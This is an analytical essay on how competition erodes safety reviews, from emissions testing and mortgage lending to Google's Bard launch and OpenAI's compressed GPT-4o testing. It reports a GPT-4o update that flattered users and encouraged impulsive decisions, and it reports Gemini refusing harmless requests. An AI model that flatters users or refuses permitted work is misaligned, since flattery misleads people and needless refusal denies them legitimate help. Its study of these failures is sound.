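Emissions tests give a cleaner measurement, because there are far more of them and each has only two outcomes. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the fee, so garages cannot compete on price. They earn much more from repairs and servicing than from the test, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed all 28 million computer-based tests at the state's 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles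 and controlled for neighborhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage.

Each extra rival raised the average pass rate of 93% by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed passed with each extra rival. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Stations with many neighbors might differ in other ways, such as having customers who maintain their cars better. Bennett and colleagues did not observe what came out of the exhaust pipe, so they had to infer leniency from who passed. Three comparisons support their interpretation:

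- Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.
- The effect was almost entirely confined to cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate. An extra rival raised their pass rate by 0.25 points but did almost nothing for newer cars.
- Owners of luxury cars seldom switch stations after a failure, and an extra rival did not detectably raise their cars' pass rate.

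New stations also responded more strongly to competition. An extra rival raised an established station's pass rate by 0.07 points, and a new station's by 0.22 points more than that. Most new stations closed within two years, so they had little future business to protect. This fits the model's prediction that an entrant with little to lose will cut its review first.

A far larger effect appeared in Chile, where the government decides how many companies can test cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. It follows the same cars and companies before and after the government brought an additional company into 13 areas, and compares them with areas that had no new entrant at the time.

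After a competitor arrived, the existing company's pass rate for the full inspection, which covers emissions and safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Its emissions pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so it rejected only half as many polluting cars as before. The effect was strongest where the company had previously had a monopoly, and further competitors added little. The existing company and its new competitor were sharing a fixed number of cars, so both would have done better if both had stayed honest, but like the two firms in the chatbot model, they did not.

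The government did not choose areas at random; it mostly added companies where the number of cars was growing. Pass rates also began to rise at least six months before the new company opened. Barahona and colleagues think that existing companies, which knew about the entry a year ahead, were building a reputation for easy passes, but something else could also have been changing in those areas. Air pollution rose by about 20% after entry, though some of that might be due to more cars on the road.

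Barahona and colleagues can also explain the small New York effect. Another competitor changes little when most stations are already lenient. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies already competed, they found virtually no effect, despite clear evidence of cheating there.

Tightening a standard may not help if the tester has discretion. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) studies a state that set stricter emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which legitimate repairs could not explain.

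### When competition raises quality

Competition often improves products. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more stock, and others that link competition to punctuality and better health outcomes. Even in Chile, inspections became 26% faster after a competitor arrived, though inspectors may have saved some of that time by checking less carefully.

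Competition among gatekeepers works better when the person choosing one wants an accurate answer. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose work improved with competition in one study. The institutions that use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and can see within months whether a forecast was right. Griffin and colleagues cite a similar contrast among rating agencies. S&P's corporate bond ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, whereas Becker and Milbourn had linked competition from Fitch, which issuers pay, to worse ratings.

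Competition among AI companies should therefore improve what users can notice. If the messaging company's chatbot keeps forgetting a user's name, the user can switch to another chatbot the same day. But few users could tell that it brings up a teenager's self-harm twice as often as the company's standard allows. A company could win customers by fixing its chatbot's memory while cutting the tests for how often it brings up self-harm.

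Recall counts are hard to interpret as a measure of whether competition makes ordinary products less safe. If a company recalls more products after a rival enters its market, the company may be shipping more defective products because its reviews before launch got worse, or it may be finding and admitting defects sooner because its monitoring after launch improved. A convincing study would need a separate count of defects.

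### What carries over to a company's own reviewers

Rating agencies and test stations are paid by the customers whose bonds and cars they assess, and those customers can go elsewhere. A company's own reviewers don't face such rivals, since the messaging company's product team can't take its chatbot to Meta for approval. Competition between products affects these reviewers indirectly, through managers who want to launch. The effect sizes from bonds and cars therefore can't be used to estimate how much competition will loosen a launch review. They would be a better guide to how outside evaluators would behave if AI companies could choose and pay them.

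New York's fleet stations resemble in-house reviewers more closely than other stations do, because they test their own organization's vehicles. Among stations with no rival nearby, fleet stations were also stricter, with a pass rate about four percentage points lower than the others', though this may be because fleet vehicles get harder use. But a fleet owner such as a police department does not lose customers when one of its vehicles fails. This evidence shows that in-house reviewers can be strict when their employer is not competing with anyone.

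Liver transplant centers competed with one another and assessed their own patients. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2010 study by their co-author Jason Snyder, which found that competition led centers to exaggerate how ill their patients were. The centers admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Competition between organizations can therefore distort their internal judgments even when no customer is choosing between assessors.

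The biggest reason to expect more erosion inside a company is that launch reviewers work for the people who want the launch. The company is their only client, sets their pay, and can often overrule them. A credit rating agency that turns down a deal still has other clients. Even so, Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and the banker then got the rating elsewhere. Outsiders rarely see a launch reviewer's decision, whereas anyone can compare a bond's rating with how the bond later performed. New York can also punish lenient inspection stations, and it revoked 66 licenses in 2010.

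The main reason to expect less erosion of launch safeguards is that a company bears some of the harm its product causes. If it launches a dangerous chatbot, it suffers the loss labeled L in the chatbot model, so it has its own reasons to want an accurate review. By contrast, S&P did not own the bonds it rated, and garage owners are barely affected by the extra pollution from cars they wrongly pass. The company's reviewers also earn no fee for approving a launch.

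This protects the review more when the chief executive decides than when a product manager does, because a chief executive has to consider the company's total losses, while a product manager may move to another job before any lawsuits arrive. The protection is also weaker when nobody can trace the harm back to the product.

If launch reviews respond to competition as Chile's test stations did, most of the loosening will come when the first serious rival appears, and some of it before that rival launches anything. Comparing AI companies that already have several strong competitors could then show almost no effect of competition, as it did among test stations in Santiago. It would be better to track one company's reviews from before its first serious rival appeared. For Google, that means starting well before November 2022.

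## Lowering the standard a product must meet

Google announced a working chatbot called Meena in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. Three people who described the process to The New York Times said Google considered it too risky for the public. Their account appears in the newspaper's April 2023 investigation, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

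Google's search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, defended this caution in October 2023, when he testified in the US government's antitrust case that releasing the technology had not yet seemed responsible "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity." But according to Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, the Justice Department argued that Google had held back because it feared for its search monopoly, and that its quick response to Microsoft and OpenAI showed it could have launched sooner.

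Both sides were trying to win a case, but both explanations may be true. The government's explanation resembles Timnit Gebru's view that Google lacked a business reason to take the risk. ChatGPT gave Google that reason, but chatbots still produced false and toxic answers.

### The code red

In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help review its AI strategy. Neither had spent much time at the company since 2019. Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023) quotes The New York Times' report that ChatGPT looked like the first notable threat in decades to Google's $149 billion search business. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

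Internal slides that the newspaper saw described how Google would get so many products through review. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase," and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

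While the Green Lane sped up reviews, recalibration changed the standard a product had to meet. The best evidence of how far that standard moved is a Bloomberg investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents.

Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, told her staff that faster releases might require compromises. Engineers still had to reach 100% in categories such as child safety. But she suggested that a product might not need 99% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, and said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something."

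Bloomberg did not report what the percentages measured. If the fairness score was the share of test questions that a product answered without bias, lowering the requirement from 99% to 80% would allow 20 times as many failures. Gennai was talking about a possible compromise in a meeting, so Google may never have made the lower figure a rule.

The employees said Google's leaders also decided to call new products "experiments" because they thought the public might then forgive the flaws. The label lowered the standard without changing any score. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai recalled Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

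### The decision to launch Bard

Shortly before launching its chatbot, Bard, Google asked its employees to test it. One concluded that it was "a pathological liar." Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, an employee posted an internal message asking the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

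In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release in a risk evaluation. People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. An anonymous former employee gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Google responded that the account was one person's view and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

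Gennai described these events differently. She told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. She said the group approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, and that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to proceed.

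Neither reply, as published, denies that she removed the recommendation. If the senior leaders never saw the recommendation, the longer list of risks was a poor substitute, because they would not have learned from it that the people who had studied those risks wanted to stop the launch. The word "experiment" was meant to make the public more forgiving, but it also became a reason for reviewers not to give an opinion on the launch.

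Google opened Bard to some users on March 21, 2023. Some employees believed that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. An Associated Press (AP) test published by Fortune (2023) gives this view a little outside support. Bard showed none of the disturbing behavior of a rival chatbot that had compared another AP reporter to Hitler. But the test was only one conversation, which is weak evidence, and a polite chatbot can still give dangerous diving advice. Being safer than rivals is also an easier standard to meet than being ready for release, and it gets easier whenever a rival launches something worse.

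### Was it erosion?

A rival's move clearly prompted the change, but it is less clear whether the evidence about risk had changed. By March 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google could observe what happened when the public used a flawed chatbot, which it could not do when it held back Meena. However, Gennai suggested the lower fairness score in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. Google's evidence about its own product was mostly unfavorable, since its employees had just found dangerous errors.

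According to Gennai, people from product, research and business made the decision. Pichai was pressing for a release. Google limited the initial launch instead of keeping the stricter standard, and in October 2023 its AI search tool was still available only to people in three countries who had opted in. A small launch reduces the number of people a product can hurt, but a disclaimer does less to protect a diver who follows the product's advice anyway.

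Google therefore appears to have lowered its standards for accuracy and fairness when it launched Bard, though it partly offset this by limiting the release. The harm to users is much harder to measure, because nobody counted the people who acted on a wrong answer. The effects of lower standards are easier to measure in mortgage lending, because lenders eventually find out which borrowers stopped paying.

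### Fannie Mae meets the market

Fannie Mae buys mortgages and guarantees payments on mortgage-backed securities. *The Role of the GSEs and Housing Policy in the Financial Crisis* (Jaffee, 2010) explains that before the crisis, Fannie had both a public mission to support the mortgage market and private shareholders who wanted profits. Fannie and its competitor Freddie Mac, which had the same mission, had more than $5.5 trillion in debt and guarantees in September 2008. Fannie's lending standards served as a launch review, because a loan had to meet them before the company would take on the loan's risk.

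By 2005, lenders could sell riskier loans to Wall Street firms instead of Fannie Mae. Countrywide, Fannie's largest source of mortgages, had loosened its lending criteria. Fannie would not buy the new loans, so Countrywide sold more of its loans elsewhere. Daniel Mudd, Fannie's chief executive at the time, told staff of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he recalled Fannie's market share falling from the mid-50s to the mid-to-high 20s, in percent (Morain, 2010, *Memorandum for the Record*).

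*All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes a presentation that Thomas Lund, Fannie Mae's head of single-family lending, gave senior colleagues in June 2005 about the company's "strategic crossroads." Lund said Fannie could "stay the course," protecting the quality of its loans but losing revenue, market share and good relations with customers, or it could "meet the market where the market is." He also told them that risk had "accelerated dramatically," listed growing fears of a housing bubble, and noted that Fannie was unfamiliar with the new kinds of credit risk.

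The next month, executives at Citibank, Fannie's second-largest seller of mortgages, warned Fannie's board that it could not keep its current strategy. Over the following two years, Citibank more than tripled its sales to Fannie of interest-only loans, on which borrowers initially repay none of the principal.

Lund told the commission that the board decided to keep its existing strategy for the time being, while Fannie developed the ability to compete in riskier loans. Yet internal reports show that Fannie's purchases of such loans were already rising by September, which lowered its standard in practice while the official one was still in force. In early 2006, the board approved a plan to "increase our penetration into subprime."

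Fannie loosened several requirements:

- **Proof of income and assets.** It bought more loans without full documentation, many of them Alt-A loans, the category just below standard mortgages.
- **Repayment.** It took on more interest-only loans.
- **Affordability.** Mudd recalled that borrowers' debts generally rose relative to their incomes.
- **Price.** It often charged less to guarantee a loan than its own models recommended for the risk.

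Mark Winer, who was responsible for the pricing models, warned that the fees on Alt-A loans were too low. He recalled an executive, Robert Levin, asking him, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?" As at NASA before the *Challenger* launch, the person urging caution had to prove the danger. Winer could not easily do so because the loans were new and there was little historical data for the models.

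Fannie did add some protection. Mudd said it charged higher fees for Alt-A loans than for standard ones and bought extra mortgage insurance. But those fees could still be too low for the risk, and a planned system for passing unwanted risk to other investors never started.

Fannie made profits in 2005 and 2006 while it took on more risk. Then house prices fell, and it reported a net loss for 2007, which the commission attributes to credit losses. The government took control of Fannie and Freddie in September 2008. In a memo on the takeover, Fannie's regulator called the company's decisions before 2007 to buy Alt-A and other risky loans "a principal contributor" to its losses.

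The newer loans had less cushion against falling home prices. According to the investment firm Dodge & Cox (2008), borrowers with loans from 2005 to 2007 owed an average of 73% of their homes' current value in early 2008, compared with 47% for older loans. Part of the gap arose because borrowers with older loans had been repaying for longer and had bought before prices peaked.

Fannie's looser standards also outlasted some of the competition that had prompted them. Its share of new mortgage securities rose from 25% in early 2007 to 50% a year later as competitors dropped out. Mudd said that Fannie began raising prices and tightening eligibility in mid-2007. But the commission found that Fannie bought more high-risk loans that year. In April, Lund had described the troubled housing market as an opportunity to regain market share.

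Fannie Mae is a clearer case of erosion than Bard. It lowered its standard in response to competitors, and its own head of lending had told colleagues that the risk was increasing. Executives and a board that wanted growth made the decisions. When the chairman introduced a new chief risk officer in 2006, he said the company had not hired the officer "to be a business dampener."

### Did government housing goals cause it?

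Peter Wallison, a member of the commission, blamed government policy instead. The US housing department required that a minimum share of the mortgages Fannie and Freddie bought go to borrowers with low or moderate incomes. *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Wallison, 2011), a set of conference slides, shows this minimum rising from 40% in 1996 to 50% in 2001. Wallison also calculated that Fannie and Freddie bore the risk on 12 million of the country's 27 million subprime and Alt-A loans.

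Some insiders supported this explanation. Mudd said Fannie's ordinary business met the goals as long as they were at or below half of its purchases, but once they rose above half, in 2005, Fannie had to seek out qualifying loans and give them preference. HousingWire reported that Levin told the commission the goals had ruined the credit strength of Fannie's books. Freddie's chief executive, Richard Syron, said he had fired the chief risk officer partly because the officer was concerned about relaxing standards to meet the goals.

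The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disputes the loan count, calling the research behind it false. Mudd also told investigators that the industry had no standard definition of either subprime or Alt-A, so any count depends on the analyst's definitions.

The timing doesn't settle the argument, because the goals became harder to meet in the same year that Fannie reconsidered its strategy. Whether the risky loans helped Fannie meet the goals is more useful evidence. Mudd said that some did, but that others turned out to make the goals harder to meet. A company interested only in the goals would have had no reason to keep buying that second group of loans.

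Armando Falcon, a former director of Fannie's regulator, testified that Fannie and Freddie bought risky loans to increase profits and regain market share, and that any progress toward the housing goals was a by-product. NCRC's *Don't Blame the Affordable Housing Goals for the Financial Crisis* (2018) quotes the commission's account of his testimony. Almost everyone in this dispute has a reason to blame someone else, including the executives, who can blame the government, and Falcon, who can blame the executives. But the regulator's takeover memo lists market share, revenue and housing goals together as motives, and Mudd said he could not rank them. Competition was very likely a major cause and the goals probably contributed, but the evidence is too limited to divide responsibility more exactly.

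### Which standards fell and which held

Both companies first lowered their standards where the harm was spread over many people and hard to measure, and kept them where the law or public anger had set a clear limit.

A manager at the messaging company looking for a standard to relax would naturally choose the one for bias. If the chatbot steered girls toward lower-paid careers slightly more often than boys, no single conversation would reveal the problem, whereas the company could face prosecution and front-page coverage if the chatbot produced illegal sexual material even once.

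Google's exceptions followed this pattern. Besides the 100% requirement for child safety, the former employee who spoke to Fox Business named two limits that survived: products could not generate child sexual abuse material or harm a politician in a way that might damage Google's image. Google had also set an absolute rule against a specific error that caused outrage in an earlier product, though it later treated bias in general as negotiable. In 2015, Google Photos embarrassed the company by labeling pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas." Three years later, Google said that it had not fixed the underlying technology and had instead blocked all results for "gorilla," "chimp" and "monkey."

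A sensible policy of protecting users from the worst harms first would explain the child-safety score, but not why Google went ahead after employees reported advice that could kill a pilot or a diver. It also would not explain a special limit for embarrassing politicians, although only one anonymous source described that limit.

Companies might also relax their standards for harms they expect to repair later. In March 2023, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. This expectation could explain some of what happened at Google, which could retrain Bard after launch, but not Fannie's decisions, because a company can't take back its guarantee of a bad mortgage.

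The harm Fannie caused was hard to measure because borrowers might not default for years and nobody had much data on how the new loans would perform. The limit that held was a numerical cap on Fannie's mortgage portfolio. Lockhart (2010), the regulator's former director, testified that after an accounting scandal the regulator fined Fannie $400 million in May 2006 and froze the portfolio at its end-of-2005 size. When Fannie sought a higher cap in August 2007, Lockhart refused, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*.

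However, the cap covered only the mortgages that Fannie owned, so Fannie could stay within it while risk grew in the mortgages it guaranteed. The regulator noted the growth in risky loans in every examination but never told Fannie to stop, and it continued to rate the quality of the company's assets as "strong."

Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and the evidence that Google kept its child-safety standard is incomplete. Gennai said the 100% requirement remained, but Google has not published Bard's score.

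### Google after Bard

Later evidence fits the pattern better on accuracy than on fairness. In 2024, Google added to its main search page what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as an unpolished version of its AI, which gave users shoddy information. But Google had not abandoned fairness, contrary to the former employee's claim. In February 2024, Raghavan explained that Google's engineers had tuned the image generator in Gemini, Bard's successor, to show a range of people, and that it did so even where this made no sense. The engineers would have had little reason to do this if they no longer cared about bias.

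In February 2025, Brin sent hundreds of Google's AI staff a memo, which The Verge published in full in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. He wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that the "final race" to human-level AI had begun. He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds," and said the company had to trust its users.

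The memo links a rival's progress to weaker safeguards, as the theory of erosion predicts. But Google also had evidence that some filters were too strict. A year earlier, Raghavan had admitted that Gemini refused harmless requests because it had become "way more cautious than we intended." Removing those refusals would be a sensible revision. Brin did not name the filters he wanted to remove or propose replacements. His only formal role at Google was a seat on the board, so the memo shows pressure from a powerful founder but does not prove that any standard changed. CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* reports that at a staff meeting in April 2026 he urged Google's AI researchers to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead, which also shows pressure but does not prove a change in standards.

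Google does not seem to have lost many customers over its early mistakes. By May 2026, it reported 900 million regular Gemini users, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In the model of two competing firms, this means L, the company's own loss from a harmful launch, was small when the harm was wrong answers. Google's leaders had bet in December 2022 that the public would forgive flawed "experiments," and with the number of users growing, they had little reason to restore the old standard.

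## Cutting the time for testing

A company can cut the time for testing without changing its written standard. This often starts when managers set a launch date before testing begins.

Say the messaging company schedules six weeks between the delivery of its chatbot's memory feature and the launch. Testing takes two weeks and fixing a problem takes three, which leaves a week to spare. Then the engineers deliver the feature three weeks late, but the launch date stays the same. Testers still have time to run the full test, but if they find on the last day that the chatbot brings up self-harm too often, only one week remains for a repair that takes three. The company must either delay the launch or ship the flaw, and if everyone knows that the date won't move, testing can't keep the flaw from reaching users.

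Testers drop the slowest tests first. Following a group of teenagers for a month might be the best way to learn how a memory feature affects them, but the testers no longer have a month. They keep the tests that software can finish overnight, even if those are worse at detecting the harm they fear most.

A fixed date also shifts the burden of proof, as the launch schedule did at NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. Once the company has told advertisers the date and booked the launch event, anyone who wants a delay needs strong evidence of danger, and a shorter test produces less evidence.

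### Drug approvals before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under review deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. It had to decide on nine in ten new drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) compared drugs the agency approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The paper found severe safety problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

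The FDA disputed the study's conclusion and pointed out mistakes in its data. Janet Woodcock, a senior official, said the agency would not approve a drug that wasn't ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug label, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change them a lot.

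Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later published a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether the deadlines had changed the agency's behavior, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For the most important new drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the approval rate among drugs still under review was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight, the rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. For other drugs, approvals bunched in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992.

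They then examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval, controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty, the company's experience and the year. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The withdrawal figure is very rough because withdrawals are rare, and its standard error implies a plausible range from about 1.5 to 32.

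Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. To check whether this explained the result, Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had taken a similar time to review before deadlines existed. The result held, but they could not rule out every hidden difference, since nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random.

A shorter review can't explain the pattern either, because a drug approved in month ten was reviewed for longer than one approved in month five. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage came from rushing the final steps. In a 2003 survey, FDA staff complained that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and made them hurry to finish drug labels. Advisory committees reviewed fewer drugs after 1992, but the evidence that they skipped near-deadline drugs in particular is weak. If labels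 were rushed, some of these drugs may have deserved approval but gone out with the wrong warnings.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may still have been worthwhile, since patients got new drugs sooner. Companies face similar incentives, because everyone notices a missed deadline immediately, while a bad approval may not be discovered for years. A launch date is harsher in one respect, because an FDA reviewer who runs out of time can still meet the deadline by rejecting the drug, while a product reviewer who says no makes the company miss its date.

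### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on May 13, 2024. The launch was the first big test of the company's frontier safety framework. According to a Washington Post investigation published two months later and reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the safety testing began. Three people familiar with the testing said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry, and that testers fit the evaluations into one week despite complaints, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

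A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they took a single week and agreed that the timing had been "squeezed," but said a week was enough. The team had held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

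The fallback was a good idea because it spared OpenAI the choice the messaging company couldn't avoid, between missing its date and releasing a model that had failed. But a fallback only helps if someone recognizes an alarming result. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the findings.

Plaintiffs have since made much stronger claims. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. Their complaint, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible." Later complaints allege that Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on May 14 and ordered GPT-4o released a day earlier, as International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market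 Without Proper Testing* recounts. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that he personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week.

The one-week test is well established because the company's own staff confirmed it. The rest is less certain. The Washington Post's account does not mention months of planned tests or an order from Altman to overrule anyone. The Carrier complaint quotes an employee's remark about the launch party, but the same words appear in the Post's story, so the quotation isn't independent confirmation. The dates fit the claim about Google but don't prove it. Internal messages could settle the matter if they come out in court, and the number of cases is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI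 in October 2026 over a range of alleged violations.

The preparedness team's hurried test also looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than the kind of harm in the lawsuits, where a lonely teenager talks to ChatGPT every night. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the Raine family's lawyers, who argue that OpenAI measured the safety of GPT-5, a later model, almost entirely with single prompts, although users are most vulnerable in long conversations. If they are right, more time would have helped only if OpenAI had spent it on different tests.

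### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The reports linked the hurry to competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

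The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes two of the complaints, which concerned what testers did as well as how long they had. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially fine-tuned models, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones. In such a test, staff give the model extra training on specialist data to see how much it could help someone make, say, a biological weapon. This takes custom data and outside experts. The safety report for o3-mini, a 2025 model, partly supports the claim, because it gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

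The other complaint was that staff often tested "checkpoints," unfinished versions that engineers later changed. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI defended its shorter testing mainly by citing automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no rule required fine-tuned tests and that it documented its methods openly. When Obsolete, a publication that covers AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

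The argument about automation is reasonable for part of the work. Software can run thousands of test conversations overnight, so faster testing can also catch more rare failures. Meta made a similar case for automating its routine reviews. But software saves less time on work that depends on outside experts, and people still have to judge whether an odd result is serious. Automation also doesn't explain why OpenAI would leave out the fine-tuned tests on its newer models.

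The six months spent testing GPT-4 and the few days spent testing o3 are also hard to compare, because GPT-4 was new to its testers, whereas teams checking o3 could reuse questions and tools from earlier models. The reports are decent evidence that testers thought the tests had become worse, but they don't show how many dangerous abilities the shorter tests missed.

### The update that flattered users

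That same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

Most of what is known about the review comes from the company. OpenAI's unusually frank *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had combined several changes that looked good separately, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert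 testers said the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used results on problems such as deception mainly to track progress. The company therefore had to weigh good scores against a few experts' unease, and it chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

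Here the people with doubts had to prove their case, and they had no measurements to counter the favorable scores. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline, so it is poor evidence that competition caused the mistake. A test for flattery might have caught the problem in an afternoon, while more days of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores.

The case also partly supports the argument for learning from public release. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days and reversed it within four. It promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block future launches even without exact measurements, and to add an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early. These rules would be stricter than the old ones if OpenAI followed them even when a rival was ahead.

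### OpenAI's own code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it topped several public rankings. On December 1, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, almost exactly three years after Google had declared one over ChatGPT. In a memo, he asked for better speed, reliability and personalization in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Newsday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he delayed other work, including advertising and AI agents.

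OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, ten days later and less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, The Verge's sources had said that the company moved the release forward from later in December. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says that some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model, but it doesn't say whether they wanted the time for safety work.

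Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products and other applications, denied that the code red had determined the date. She told reporters that the model had been in development for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Customers had been trying it for several weeks, so a version existed before Altman's memo. Simo also said that the model did better on tests involving self-harm and emotional reliance, and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

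Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can bring forward the launch of a model it has spent months building. But the early customers' tests are weak evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI named businesses such as Zoom, Shopify and the legal startup Harvey, which tested how well the model did their work and were unlikely to notice if it flattered a distressed teenager.

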